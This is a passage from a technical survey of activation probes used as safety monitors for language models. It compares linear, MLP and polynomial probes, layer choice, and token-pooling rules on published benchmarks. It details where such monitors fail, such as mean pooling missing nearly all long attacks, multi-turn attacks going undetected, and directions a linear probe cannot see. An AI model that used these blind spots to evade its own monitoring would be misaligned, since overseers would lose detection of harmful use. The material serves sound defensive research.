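Moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change its score. For example, the corrected probe with weights (0.5, 4) gives (0, 0) and (8, −1) the same score, even though they are four standard deviations apart in the first coordinate. If some kind of harm moves activations only in that direction, the probe can't detect it at any threshold. Training on examples of that harm may turn w towards that direction, but the probe still has to detect every kind of harm with a single direction.

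Two probes with different weights can therefore behave alike if they differ only in directions along which the data hardly vary. For this reason, Ying and colleagues compare probes by what amounts to the correlation between their scores on a dataset. They took probes trained on one dataset, tested them on a second, and correlated each probe's scores there with those of a probe trained on the second dataset. This correlation accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset in every condition, while the ordinary cosine similarity between the two probes' weights accounted for as little as 6%.

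Linear probes cannot separate some arrangements of harmful and harmless examples. Suppose the harmful examples cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes then average (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero. No straight line separates the harmful clusters from the harmless ones, and logistic regression learns weights of zero and scores every example 0.5. The product of the two coordinates, x₁x₂, does separate the classes, since it is about 1 for harmful examples and about −1 for harmless ones.

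A linear probe can handle most combinations of features. For example, a request might count as harmful only if it names a dangerous pathogen and also asks how to spread it. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive only when both are present, so a linear probe can apply this rule. It fails with the two features alone when one counts as evidence for or against harm depending on whether the other is present. But the language model may already have combined them into a third direction in its activations, which a linear probe can use. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a curved boundary, such as an MLP's, helps.

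### The MLP probe

An MLP probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activation and the logit. With a single hidden layer,

h = ReLU(Ax + c)  and  z = v · h + b

Each row of the matrix A is a direction, like the w of a linear probe, and c holds one offset per row. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The last step applies a linear probe to the hidden values h instead of to x.

Two hidden units are enough to classify the four clusters above correctly. Let the rows of A be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with c = 0, v = (1, 1) and b = −1. The harmful clusters produce hidden values of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both get a logit of 1. The harmless clusters both produce (0, 0) and get a logit of −1.

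An MLP probe with d input coordinates and one layer of m hidden units has m(d + 2) + 1 parameters. For d = 4,096 and m = 100, that is 409,801 parameters, about 100 times as many as the 4,097 in a linear probe. Builders train it on the same cross-entropy loss as logistic regression, using backpropagation to calculate how each parameter affects the loss. The starting weights have to be random because hidden units that start out identical would stay identical. Unlike the logistic-regression loss, this loss can have many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different probes.

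Kramár and colleagues use two hidden layers of 100 units each. They train for 1,000 steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser, using the whole training set at each step. The learning rate is 0.0001, and a weight decay of 0.003 serves as the penalty. Despite the many passes over a small dataset, they saw at most mild overfitting, with performance on the validation sets hardly falling as the probe fitted its training examples more closely.

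The probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface* is much larger. It takes the last token's activation at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and passes it through layers of 2,048, 2,048, 512, 512 and 64 units before the output. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units to discourage overfitting. The paper reports 12.6 million parameters, but the listed layers add up to about 13.9 million. The reported figure matches the first two layers alone.

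It reports each result as an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). The probe scored 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, which are public sets of harmful and harmless text. WildGuard, an external classifier with 7 billion parameters, scored 84% on BeaverTails and 82% on AEGIS 2.0.

The results show that a probe can compete with a far larger classifier, but they don't show that the probe needs to be an MLP. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports no linear probe for comparison, and one might have done as well, since the paper's conclusion describes the safety information in the activations as linearly separable. The 99% comes from the easier part of WildJailbreak, because the researchers left out the adversarial prompts, which disguise the request. They also trained the probe on examples from each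 benchmark they tested it on, an advantage that a general-purpose classifier may not have had.

### Polynomial probes, and whether extra capacity helps

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained linear and non-linear probes on the same activations. They also introduced a third kind of probe, which starts with a linear one and adds products of coordinates:

z = b + w · x + (products of two coordinates) + (products of three) + …

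Each product has its own weight. The product x₁x₂ that solved the four-cluster problem is one of the second-order terms. These terms alone would need about 29 million weights for Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 coordinates. The researchers therefore build the terms of order k as a weighted sum of (u · x)ᵏ over 64 learned directions u. This takes about 344,000 parameters for each order, or 1.4 million for a probe with terms up to the fifth order.

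The probe is trained one order at a time. The linear part is fitted first and frozen, then the second-order terms are fitted to reduce the remaining cross-entropy loss and frozen, and so on for higher orders. The probe therefore works as a classifier at whichever order the calculation stops. When all the orders were trained together, the probe was unreliable if stopped early.

An operator can save computation by stopping when the linear part gives a score close to 0 or 1 and calculating the next order only for uncertain cases. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the calculation would stop for a request that scores 0.93 and continue for one that scores 0.65. On Gemma-3-27B, suitable cut-offs often gave about the same F1 as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per request than the linear probe.

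The comparison used WildGuardMix, a public dataset with about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them adversarial. The researchers set aside a random fifth of the training prompts for validation and averaged the results over five random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training). The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Monitored model | Linear, validation | MLP, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test |
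|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

On validation prompts from the same pool as the training prompts, the MLP beat the linear probe by 1.3 points on average. Its advantage fell to 0.5 points on the test prompts. For Qwen3-30B it fell from 1.8 points to zero, because the MLP's extra capacity had fit patterns in the training pool that the test set did not share. The polynomial probe kept more of its advantage, about 0.9 points on average. All the probes lost between 9 and 14 points from validation to test, many times more than any of them gained from being non-linear. For a builder with limited time, collecting more varied training data is probably more useful than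 making the probe more flexible.

Oldfield and colleagues report that, on some models, the polynomial probe improved accuracy over the linear probe by up to 10% for certain categories of harmful prompt, a gain that averages can hide. The extra terms may be worth having if a monitor is meant to catch one of those categories.

The polynomial also lets a builder calculate how much each pair of coordinates added to a score, though in practice this explains little. For a request for nuclear bomb instructions, the second-order probe gave a logit of 18.11, but the most influential pairs each contributed only about 0.005.

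Whether extra capacity helps depends largely on the amount of training data. Oldfield and colleagues had tens of thousands of varied prompts. They did not test small training sets, where they expect both polynomial and MLP probes to need stronger regularisation to avoid overfitting. With a few hundred examples, a linear probe can fit the training set perfectly, so a hidden layer can't improve the fit and only adds more ways to reach it. Extra capacity is more promising when a linear probe still makes mistakes on its own training data and has stopped improving with more examples, as the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* did. Even then, the builder should measure the gain on data from a separate source, because validation data from the training pool would have made the MLP on Qwen3-30B look worthwhile.

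### Random seeds and fair baselines

An MLP's result depends on its random starting weights, so a builder can train it many times and keep the best version. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe architectures with 100 random seeds and kept the version of each with the lowest validation loss. They defined this loss as a weighted average of false positive and false negative rates, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary traffic.

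The selected seed lowered the test loss by 0.003 for the typical architecture and by 0.008 on average, compared with the median seed. The average is higher because two of the ten architectures improved by 0.023 and 0.031. For one architecture, the selected seed was slightly worse than the median. The simplest linear probe's test loss barely varied. It was 0.064 with the median seed, 0.062 with the selected seed and 0.061 with the best of all 100 seeds. Some of the other architectures had seeds that did much better on the test set than the selected one, but selection on the validation data missed them.

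Architecture made far more difference than the choice of seed. Kramár and colleagues report 0.025 for the best architecture and 0.064 for the linear probe, a gap 13 times the typical gain from choosing a seed. (Their detailed results give the best median as 0.027, which doesn't change the conclusion.) They recommend working on architecture first and trying several seeds mainly to avoid an unlucky one.

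The best architectures add hidden layers and also change how the probe combines tokens, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of non-linearity.

The linear baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Kramár and colleagues ran a second comparison on 12 public classification tasks, including truthfulness, ethics and news topics, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. Their own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a linear probe fitted by logistic regression in an earlier study and 0.975 for the best of the new architectures. They attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. The best architecture gained 0.161 over their linear probe but only 0.031 over the earlier study's. The size of the gain also varied by task. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token,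 raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.94 on everyday moral judgements but made no difference on political news.

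## Choosing which layers to read

The formulas so far use one activation from one layer. A builder can also concatenate the activations of several layers, or of all of them, which means joining them end to end into one longer vector.

### How the probe grows

With activations x₁ to xₖ from k layers, a linear probe on the concatenated vector computes

z = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + wₖ · xₖ + b

Each layer has its own weights, so a probe on k layers of width d has k × d weights plus the offset. Using the dimensions that McKenzie and colleagues list for three open models, the number of weights is:

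| Model | Layers | Width | One layer | Four layers | All layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 5,376 | 5,376 | 21,504 | 333,312 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 655,360 |

A probe that learns weights for several layers together can use changes between layers as well as the values at each layer. Suppose that, along some direction, one harmless prompt measures 1 at both layer 10 and layer 20, and another measures 4 at both. One harmful prompt rises from 1 at layer 10 to 3 at layer 20, and another rises from 4 to 6. No threshold at either layer separates the two classes, but a probe with a weight of −1 on the layer 10 value and +1 on the layer 20 value gives both harmless prompts 0 and both harmful ones 2.

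Concatenation suits some probe-fitting methods better than others. With all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B concatenated, LDA would need a covariance matrix with about 8.6 billion distinct entries, and an MLP probe with 100 hidden units would grow from about 410,000 parameters for one layer to about 13 million. Logistic regression needs only the 131,072 weights in the table.

### Picking one layer on held-out data

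Tsatsos gives a complete procedure for choosing a single layer. It uses XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. One safe prompt, for example, asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorts the prompts into eight groups, keeping safe prompts together with the unsafe ones that share their wording, and then proceeds as follows:

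1. Set one group aside for testing.
2. At every layer, fit a mean-difference probe on six of the remaining seven groups and measure how well it separates safe from unsafe prompts in the seventh.
3. Repeat step 2 until each of the seven groups has been the held-out one, and average the seven results for each layer.
4. Choose the layer with the best average.
5. Train the final logistic-regression probe on all seven groups at that layer, and test it on the group from step 1.
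6. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the eight groups as the test group, and average the results.

For a model with 32 layers, this sweep takes 32 × 7 × 8 = 1,792 fits. Mean-difference fits take little compute, so the sweep is quick once the activations are available. But the best layer for a mean-difference probe may not be the best for logistic regression, so a builder with more time could run the sweep with the type of probe they plan to deploy.

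The chosen layer varied with the group that Tsatsos set aside. It ranged from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B, and it was layer 43 in six of the eight runs for Qwen2.5-32B. Tsatsos then repeated the main experiment, which measures how well a probe carries over to later versions of a model, using each model's median chosen layer throughout. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the exact layer matters little within a broad range.

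Anyone copying a layer number should check how the study counts. Tsatsos counts from 0, so layer 17 is the eighteenth. The software library Tsatsos used also applies a final normalisation step to the last layer's activations, but not to the other layers', before returning them.

### Why the test data must play no part

The highest-scoring layer's measured score tends to be too high, because the layer was chosen partly for its lucky errors. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.90, and a small test set adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each measurement. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 scores would average about 0.94. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations and so make similar errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. In Tsatsos's procedure, the group set aside in step 1 has no influence on the choice of layer,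 so the chosen layer's score on that group is free of this bias.

The fixed-layer check is slightly less strict because it uses the median of the layers chosen in all eight runs, so every group had some influence on the layer. Tsatsos also tested the fixed-layer probes on 2,474 prompts from other sources, which had no influence on either the layer or the weights.

Holding out whole groups also matters because a random split would put prompts with the same alarming words in both the fitting and held-out data. The sweep could then favour a layer where the probe is good at detecting those words.

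### What single-layer studies chose

McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They chose it by five-fold cross-validation on their synthetic training messages, without using the outside test datasets. Their published curve, for a probe that averages over tokens, peaks at layer 30 and declines slowly after that, but they had already chosen layer 31 in an earlier run with an early probe design and kept it for all the architectures they compared. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model.

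*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports a refusal signal in late layers, which is another reason to prefer middle layers. If a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt in the selection data, a late layer that tracks refusal could score highest in the layer sweep. The builder can guard against this by including harmful requests that the model answers.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared the first, middle and last layers directly. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, on the last token of each prompt. The training data combined harmless instructions from one public dataset, Alpaca, with harmful questions from another, BeaverTailsEval. They then measured accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two sources and on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that the classifier had not seen:

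| Model | Layer | Familiar sources | AdvBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

The middle and last layers score within 0.3 points of each other on familiar sources, which gives almost no basis for choosing between them. On AdvBench they differ by up to 10 points, and the better layer depends on the model. A builder who selects a layer using only familiar sources may therefore miss a difference that matters later.

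The AdvBench figures do not rank the layers cleanly either. Every AdvBench prompt is harmful, so accuracy is the true positive rate at the default threshold, and a layer's probe could score higher just by flagging more prompts, harmful or not. The first layer is clearly the worst in all three models. But even the best layer misses more than half of the harmful requests, so changing the layer does not fix the poor generalisation that Wang and colleagues set out to explain.

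### Reading every layer

The main evidence for using all the layers comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who varied the number of layers in a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer was harmful and the probe never flagged it.

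About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. The test was static because people wrote the attacks before this probe existed. The result also comes from only one model, and the probe had other features designed for scoring an answer as the model writes it, so a simpler probe might gain a different amount from reading all layers.

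Cunningham and colleagues do not explain why the extra layers help. Different attacks may be easiest to detect at different depths, or the probe may use changes between layers, as in the example with two measurements. Combining many noisy readings may also give a steadier score. But a probe on more layers also has more parameters, which might account for part of the gain. This could be tested by giving a single-layer MLP probe about as many parameters as the all-layer linear probe. If the all-layer probe still did better, parameter count alone could not be the reason.

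Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their single-layer probes with all-layer probes, so it is unknown how much performance they lost by reading only one layer. With a few hundred examples, one layer is the safer starting point because extra layers, like extra hidden units, make overfitting more likely.

### Residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs

Most of these studies read the residual stream, but a builder can instead read what each step adds to it. If a is the output of a layer's attention step and m is the output of its feed-forward step, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

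x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Researchers often call m the MLP output because the feed-forward step is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) inside the model, separate from any MLP probe. All three vectors have the same width, so a linear probe has the same number of weights whichever one it reads.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using linear probes on all layers. It measured log-space AUROC, which puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. On this scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, so the measure emphasises the low false positive rates that a monitor needs.

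For chemical weapons, MLP outputs were best on all three models, beating the residual stream by 12 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen and 10.9 on Gemma. The residual stream also did worse with other ways of combining token scores, typically by 7 to 12 points. For biological weapons, the differences were smaller. Attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.4 on Gemma, and MLP outputs beat it by 3.6 on Qwen.

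He and colleagues conclude that the residual stream consistently underperforms, but their results include an exception. On the biological tests with Llama, attention outputs beat MLP outputs by 3.5 points and the residual stream by only 1.5, so the residual stream was about 2 points better than the MLP outputs. The smallest gaps may also be noise, since their main probe's score on the chemical tests with Llama had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points.

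They used attention outputs for their main biological results and MLP outputs for the chemical ones. They say this choice was "based on empirical performance" but don't name the data behind it. If they compared the options on the test sets, the main scores are somewhat inflated, as they are when a builder picks a layer on test data. But chance differences among three options are unlikely to produce a 12-point gap.

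It is not clear why the residual stream did worse. An all-layer probe can recover the sum a + m by subtracting one layer's residual stream from the next, but it can't recover a and m separately. A signal that is clear in the MLP output might therefore be harder to detect once the attention output is added. The residual stream may also be harder to fit, because successive layers largely repeat one another and, as Tsatsos notes, a few coordinates have very large values. Standardising each kind of activation and tuning the training settings for each would help to show which explanation is right. Until then, builders should compare kinds of activation, as well as layers, on held-out data.

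### What the extra layers cost

Storage is the largest resource requirement. At two bytes per number, activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 8 kilobytes per token. He et al. report that their weapons-related exchanges average about 3,000 tokens, so 10,000 such exchanges would take up about 246 gigabytes for one layer and 7.9 terabytes for all 32. A layer sweep can avoid most of this by keeping one vector per prompt at each layer. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens, which takes about 118 megabytes for 450 prompts and 32 layers.

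Activations from more layers take longer to store and load, which explains why two companies give opposite advice about saving them. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, which let them reuse the same single-layer data while an automated search tried about 2,500 probe designs. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing activations during training, because storing and loading them for their all-layer probes took far longer than running the model again. To recompute less, they train several versions of the probe on each fresh batch.

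An all-layer probe adds negligible computation once it is running, as the earlier operation counts showed. The system can add each layer's contribution to a running total as that layer finishes, so it doesn't have to assemble the long vector. However, the all-layer score is ready only after the last layer, whereas a probe on layer 31 of 80 can score a request before the remaining layers have run.

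## Combining the scores of many tokens

A linear probe computes a logit for each token of a request, and pooling combines these logits into one score for the whole request. The choice of pooling rule matters most when only a few words in a long document are harmful.

In the formulas below, z_t = w · x_t + b is the logit at token t, and the prompt has T tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 10 consecutive tokens, each with a logit of +5, and the other 990 tokens each have a logit of −1. A second prompt of the same length is harmless, but one stray token has a logit of +5 and the other 999 have logits of −1. A good rule for combining the logits gives the first prompt a positive score and the second a negative one.

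### Last token, mean and maximum

The last-token rule keeps only the final logit:

z = z_T

Using the final token's score alone works only if the model's attention has carried the evidence forward to that position. The final activation also partly reflects how the request ends, such as with a question mark or a line of code. If both example prompts end on an ordinary token, both score −1.

The mean gives every token the same weight:

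z = (1/T) Σ_t z_t

For a linear probe, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean activation, so the builder can store one vector per prompt. Averaging usually fails because many low-scoring tokens dilute a few high-scoring ones. For example, if 10 tokens in a harmful prompt score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the mean is (10 × 5 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, so the probe misses the prompt. If a harmless prompt scores −0.99, ordinary variation between prompts would hide the difference.

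The maximum keeps the highest logit:

z = max_t z_t

This gives both the harmful prompt and the harmless prompt a score of +5. Longer prompts are more likely to cause false alarms because each extra token is another chance for one. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a harmless million-token prompt almost always would.

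"Max pooling" can also mean taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens and scoring the resulting vector, which can give a different result from taking the highest token logit. For example, with weights (1, 1), tokens at (3, −2) and (−1, 4) have logits of 1 and 3. The coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 4), which has a logit of 7 even though no token has that activation.

The coordinate-wise maximum has done well on some tasks other than detecting harmfulness. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that it beat the mean at detecting made-up answers in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with average AUROC gains of 0.015 to 0.021. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested probes on company text and found that the coordinate-wise maximum worked best for social and governance matters, while the last token worked best for environmental ones. These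 studies show that the best rule depends on how the evidence is spread through the text.

### Softmax and attention weighting

Softmax weighting lies between the mean and the maximum. It averages the logits but gives higher ones more weight:

z = Σ_t a_t z_t, where a_t = e^(z_t/φ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/φ)

The temperature φ sets how strongly the rule favours high logits. A very large φ gives the mean and a very small one gives the maximum. At φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues use, the harmful prompt scores −0.81, so the probe misses it. At φ = 1 it scores +3.8, but the harmless prompt with the stray word also becomes positive, at +0.7. Longer prompts still dilute the harmful tokens. With the same ten in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the score at φ = 1 falls to −0.77.

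An attention probe learns the weights separately from the evidence. It has a query vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and a value vector v, which determines what each token contributes:

z = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = e^(q · x_t) / Σ_j e^(q · x_j)

An attention probe can therefore learn to ignore a word that sounds alarming but is usually harmless. It can also put the most weight on the wrong words. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the value score was highest at "jammer", but the largest weights went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

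Long prompts can also dilute attention weights. Suppose, as in the example, that the ten harmful tokens have value scores of +5 and the rest have −1. The pooled score is positive only if the harmful tokens receive more than a sixth of the total weight. In a 1,000-token prompt, this requires q · x_t to be about 3.0 higher on those tokens than elsewhere. In a million-token prompt it must be about 9.9 higher, and training on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap.

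### Moving averages, windows and MultiMax

A harmful passage usually runs for several tokens, while a stray word does not. An exponential moving average (EMA) uses this difference by smoothing the logits before taking the maximum:

E_t = α z_t + (1 − α) E_(t−1), and z = max_t E_t

With α = 0.5, the ten harmful tokens bring the average to +4.99. The stray word brings it to 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = +2, so this rule still produces a false alarm.

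Cunningham and colleagues introduced the EMA probe in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*. They train it as a mean probe and apply the moving average only when scoring new prompts. They also pass each logit through the sigmoid before averaging, whereas Google DeepMind's version averages the raw logits. After the sigmoid, one token can add at most 0.5 to the average. With raw logits, a single token at +20 would raise the average from −1 to +9.5. The stray word in the example still causes a false alarm with the sigmoid, because it brings the average to 0.63.

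The maximum of rolling means averages every run of W consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

z = max_i (1/W) Σ_(t=i)^(i+W−1) z_t

With W = 10, the harmful passage scores +5 and the stray word scores (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, so this rule classifies both prompts correctly. But two stray words within ten tokens of each other would score +0.2. If the window is too long, the harmful passage's score is diluted again. With W = 100, it scores −0.4.

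| Pooling rule | Harmful passage of 10 tokens | One stray word |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last token | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | +5 | +5 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| EMA with α = 0.5, then maximum | +4.99 | +2 |
| Maximum of 10-token means | +5 | −0.4 |
| Maximum of 40-token means | +0.5 | −0.85 |

MultiMax, from Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini, takes several maxima and adds them up. A small MLP first transforms each activation x_t into a vector y_t. Each of several heads then has its own value vector v_h:

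z = Σ_h max_t (v_h · y_t)

Different heads can detect different kinds of evidence, and harmless text does not dilute a head's maximum score. The typical error is a high total score from a few unrelated words in a long document, because each head's maximum can come from a token anywhere in the prompt.

The same researchers also built a rolling attention probe, which computes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and keeps the highest window score. Each token's weight is relative to only the nine other tokens in its window, so a longer prompt does not dilute it.

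### Results on short inputs

McKenzie and colleagues compared six of these rules on Llama-3.3-70B: last token, mean, maximum, softmax, attention and the maximum of 40-token means. They trained each probe three times on their synthetic high-stakes messages and tested it on outside datasets with inputs of at most 4,000 tokens.

Attention, softmax and the mean did best. The two maximum rules came close to them only on a set of conversations between doctors and patients, where single words may be enough to show that the stakes are high. The last token did consistently poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the averaging rules did better because judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation.

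Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, at more than 0.95, but its lead over softmax and the mean was small, and softmax scored slightly higher on the test data. The mean performed best when there were few training examples, so it is a reasonable starting point for a builder with little data and short inputs.

The attention probe still made errors caused by single words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but did not flag the same message without the word "emergency".

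Attention probes also did well in Google DeepMind's tests on public classification tasks, where the training and test data came from the same source. An attention probe with ordinary weighted averaging matched the best designs and beat attention probes that used MultiMax by 0.006 in median AUROC.

Researchers now commonly compare four of the rules: the mean, the last token, attention and the maximum of 16-token means. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses all four to score whole exchanges on Qwen2.5-32B. It caps inputs at 1,536 tokens, so its results cannot show how the rules behave on long documents.

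### Results on long inputs

Google DeepMind's researchers found the largest differences on long documents. They trained nearly all their probes on prompts of under 10,000 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and, like the long attacks, consisted mostly of code.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The "missed" columns show the share of attacks that a detector did not flag, and the "flagged" columns show the share of harmless prompts that it flagged. "Trained A, scored B" means the researchers trained the probe with rule A and used rule B on the test prompts.

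| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Short hard negatives flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 11.41 | 0.5 | 8.20 |
| Linear, EMA then maximum | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 16.78 | 13.55 | 75.41 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 10.07 | 0.0 | 3.28 |
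| Trained attention, scored MultiMax | 8.35 | 0.0 | 2.70 | 17.45 | 43.97 | 70.49 |
| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 4.70 | 7.76 | 3.28 |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 6.71 | 1.23 | 11.48 |
| Trained rolling attention, scored MultiMax | 8.12 | 1.73 | 22.01 | 12.75 | 1.85 | 11.48 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 7.04 | 1.17 | 4.92 |
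| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 14.09 | 0.7 | 19.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 6.71 | 0.2 | 13.11 |

The mean linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, while the plain attention probe missed 9.98% and 87.88%, respectively. These increases are consistent with the dilution arithmetic. The mean probe flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so at this threshold it barely distinguished between them. The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further study, missed 3.03% of long attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

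The maximum-like rules caught nearly all the long attacks, but some of them also flagged far too many harmless prompts. The EMA probe, for example, missed 1.73% of long attacks and flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts. It missed 5.41% of multi-turn attacks and flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, because it was detecting the topic more than the intent.

An attention probe switched to MultiMax after training missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts, compared with 7.76% for a probe trained with MultiMax from the start. Training with MultiMax lowers even the probe's highest scores on harmless prompts, while training an attention probe lowers only a weighted average. Training with MultiMax doesn't always prevent false alarms, though, since a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

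Multi-turn attacks remained hard to detect for every detector that raised few false alarms. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer but flagged about a fifth of the harmless multi-turn conversations. A probe that uses a ten-token window can detect a harmful sentence, but intent that builds up over several turns may not be concentrated in any one passage. The probe can detect such intent only if the model's attention has already carried information from the earlier turns into the activations in that window.

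Small differences in the table may be noise. The percentages for multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 conversations. The gap between 4.92% and 11.48% would be four conversations. Most of the long-attack figures fit a set of 231 prompts, so 1.73% and 3.03% would be four and seven misses. The difference between 87.88% and 3.03% is far too large to be noise.

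### Long training data, and the comparison with language models

An attention probe can also learn to handle long prompts by training on them. One probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The activations of prompts with up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the training program has to keep moving data in and out. The rolling attention probe gets most of the benefit by changing the pooling rule.

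The researchers also use the weighted loss from seed selection to compute a single test error for each detector, which also covers two sets of disguised attacks. The loss counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. In their main results, the rolling attention probe scored with MultiMax has a test error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest model. These results do not support the researchers' statement that the probe outperforms all the language models they tested, since it beats only Flash-Lite.

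Applying the published weights to the published error rates gives somewhat different totals, in which the probe overtakes Pro but not Flash. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, so the safest reading is that the best probes and the two larger models are comparable on this test.

The selected probe's advantage over older probes is more certain. When the researchers resampled their training runs, it beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resamples and the linear probes in all of them.

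### Searching for a pooling rule automatically

Google DeepMind's researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for better probe designs. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, scores each version and builds on the best ones. The researchers started with a plain attention probe and scored each version by its worst weighted error across several validation sets, which included long prompts.

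The search closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one. An early version arrived at MultiMax with a learned weight for each head in place of a plain sum. The final version also records the lowest values. After an MLP step, it computes several features for each token, multiplies each feature by a learned gate, and pools them as

u = [max_t V_t, −min_t V_t] and z = w · u

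where V_t holds the gated features at token t. A feature that falls very low anywhere in the prompt can therefore affect the score as much as one that rises very high. Penalties in the training loss encourage small weights and discourage the features from duplicating one another.

This final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. It flagged only 0.1% of ordinary short prompts, the lowest rate of any detector in the comparison. The automated search matched the selected, hand-designed probe but did not clearly improve on it. The final design's test error was 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, and the selected probe did better 51% of the time in the resampling test.

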